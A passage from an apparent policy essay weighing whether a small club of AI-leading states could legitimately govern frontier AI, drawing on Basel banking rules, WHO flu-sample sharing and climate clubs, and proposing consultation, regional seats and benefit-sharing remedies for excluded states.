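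The other process, the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, first met in Geneva on 6–7 July. Xinhua's *Global conference calls for building inclusive, beneficial AI governance system* (2026) reports that the UN technology envoy, Amandeep Singh Gill, said there that AI was too consequential for a few to shape. The Dialogue will next meet in New York in May 2027 (王 and 陈, *综述丨国际社会呼吁构建包容普惠的人工智能治理体系*, 2026). Two days a year gives governments a chance to be heard, but it is far too little time to negotiate inspections.

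### Information and enforcement

Founders can learn some things about outsiders from sources such as satellite images of data centres, but they cannot easily learn how an AI system failed in a hospital in Togo, or which local company bought a shipment of chips, unless someone there tells them.

Governments sometimes withhold information when they think others will get the benefits. In 2007 Indonesia stopped sharing samples of the H5N1 bird flu virus with the World Health Organization's laboratory network, because foreign companies could use them to make vaccines that Indonesians could not afford. Four years later WHO members agreed on a system in which vaccine makers that use the network pay towards its costs and promise a share of vaccines or other help during a pandemic.

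Indonesia's vote in the WHO had not been enough to get it a better deal. It got one because it had something that others needed. Many small states have less leverage over AI, but a country with a busy port could refuse to share its customs records until members offered something in return.

The banking evidence suggests that a club could get a lot of information from non-members without giving them a vote. Regulators from member and non-member countries already meet in regional networks to compare experiences. AI inspectors and customs officers could do the same. These contacts would be less useful for learning about secret projects, which a government might hide from its own regulators.

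A vote might matter more for enforcement, since searching cargo or closing an illegal data centre takes money and political support. Walter suggests that governments may be less willing to comply with rules they regard as illegitimate, but did not test this. The East Asian cases show only that weak enforcement can have other causes. Founders should therefore not expect a vote to make a government enforce the rules, and should budget for inspectors and training whether or not they offer one.

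### Suitable rules and a share of the benefits

The best-documented harm of exclusion in banking is that the rules suit the countries that wrote them. Basel I was about 30 pages long, Basel II more than 300 and Basel III more than 600. Some of the simpler methods in Basel II rely on private credit ratings, which few companies have in many developing countries. Only 19 of the 100 jurisdictions that Jones and Zeitz examined let banks use their own risk models, the most demanding option. In *Mind the Gap*, Beck, Jones and Knaack conclude that adopting the rules without adapting them carries substantial costs and risks for developing countries, especially the poorest.

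Membership does not always solve this problem. South Africa joined in 2009, before the committee agreed on Basel III. One new rule required banks to hold enough safe assets to survive a 30-day crisis, but regulators expected South Africa to have too few government bonds for its banks to comply.

Outsiders could at least choose which Basel rules to adopt, because the committee did not punish them for leaving some out. States would lose that freedom if an AI club made chip sales depend on full compliance. Many would struggle to audit models or investigate incidents as required, because that work needs specialists. Song Haitao, a member of the UN panel who heads an AI institute in Shanghai, told the Geneva meeting that countries of the Global South generally lack capacity in technical evaluation, safety audits and standard-setting. A club that did not consult them could easily set duties they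 could not carry out.

There is less evidence on whether exclusion would deprive states of a fair share of AI's benefits. Members could share those benefits generously without giving outsiders a vote, but outsiders would have no way to stop members from changing their minds. Recipients would need a safeguard like the one in the Montreal Protocol's fund, where developing countries hold half of the seats on the committee. Without one, "sharing benefits" could mean whatever American and Chinese companies wanted to sell.

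### Whether people would accept a club

A body has legitimacy when people accept its right to make rules, including rules they dislike. *Minilateralism or the UNFCCC* (Gampfer 2016) reports experiments in which nationally representative samples of people in the United States and India evaluated possible climate agreements. The experiments varied features of the agreements, such as the share of emissions covered and the treatment of non-members, to estimate how each affected support.

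Gampfer found little support for climate clubs in themselves, but more for certain designs, especially those that combined benefits reserved for members with sanctions on non-members. This is a problem for an AI club, because the features that could make it popular at home are the ones most likely to anger governments outside it. The results come from two large emitters, both obvious candidates for a climate club, so they don't show how people in a country with no prospect of joining would react. Attitudes to AI may also differ from attitudes to climate policy.

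Inclusive talks can also lose legitimacy if they achieve nothing. Falkner (2015) argues that clubs might help restore the climate regime's legitimacy at a time when shifts in power have slowed the wider negotiations. Including all 193 governments in talks on frontier AI would reassure few people if a system caused a disaster while those governments were still discussing definitions.

### Slow and blocked universal forums

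When Falkner wrote, more than two decades of climate negotiations had produced no effective response to global warming. Nearly every state agreed to the Paris Agreement two months later, but it lets each state choose its own target, which would not work for a limit on AI training.

Decision rules, as well as the number of members, can make agreement difficult. The Conference on Disarmament in Geneva has just 65 members but decides by consensus, and it has not negotiated a treaty since 1996. For years Pakistan alone blocked talks on banning the production of material for nuclear bombs. A universal forum with majority voting might move faster than a small one in which every member has a veto.

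Majority voting has its own weakness, because the UN General Assembly cannot impose a training limit on a state that votes no. In February 2026 the Assembly approved the scientific panel's members by 117 votes to 2, with the United States voting against. The panel could begin work without American consent, but a training limit would need it. The American government told the Security Council in September 2025 that it rejected centralised international control of AI, so a universal negotiation might produce a treaty without the country that has most of the compute.

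### Partial remedies

Founders could consult outsiders without giving them control over the training limit. Members might publish each proposed rule 60 days before voting on it and reply to every government that commented. They would need an exception for emergencies, with consultation afterwards. Judging by the Basel Committee's consultative group, the governments with the most staff will tend to dominate such discussions.

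Writing a rule together may work better than asking for comments on a finished draft. In 1996 a joint group that included regulators from outside the Group of Ten and from offshore financial centres proposed ways to improve supervision of cross-border banks. Regulators from 140 countries later endorsed its report, according to the Basel Committee's history. Their endorsement does not show that they applied the proposals, but the group did include some of the regulators who would have to. An AI club could likewise include regulators from non-member states when it writes its rules on incident reporting and chip inspections.

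If the 118 countries in the UN's count shared four regional seats on a council, each representative would speak for about 30 governments. The 2009 enlargement of the Basel Committee suggests that these representatives would need expert staff. Five specialists for each seat, at an illustrative $200,000 a year each, would cost $4 million a year, which is very little compared with the cost of a large data centre. The representatives could have full votes on reporting rules and assistance, but not on loosening the training limit.

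Velasco, Martinet and colleagues (2025), in *The Future of the AI Summit Series*, propose a weaker version for the summits that began at Bletchley Park. A core group of leading AI countries would discuss the governance of advanced AI, while a wider group discussed AI's uses in the public interest. Hosting would rotate among regions where possible, and the organisers would hold regular talks with the UN.

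Velasco and colleagues' plan would keep the discussion of advanced AI small, but most states would have no say on the subject that could harm them most. Only core countries could bid to host or choose between the bids, so a region without a core member could never get a turn to host. The plan would also bring leading AI companies into the core discussions, possibly as observers, so some companies would attend talks that most governments could not.

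**Benefit sharing.** The flu agreement suggests linking benefits to something members need. An AI club could pay for regulators, and for computing time at monitored sites, in countries that report incidents and share customs data. The treaty should set the amount by formula, because founders could otherwise cut the payments once they had the information. This would meet some of the requests from India and Africa, though no club is likely to match the $60 billion African governments proposed.

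The easiest remedy is to publish the reasons for decisions. The WTO's appeals body objected to the American shrimp ban partly because countries seeking approval got no formal hearing and no written explanation if the United States refused. An AI inspectorate could give a hearing and a written explanation to any state it denied access to chips. The explanation would have to leave out laboratories' secrets and intelligence from other governments, so the state could not always check the full case against it. A small independent panel with access to the confidential evidence could review those decisions, provided neither the United States nor China chose all its members.
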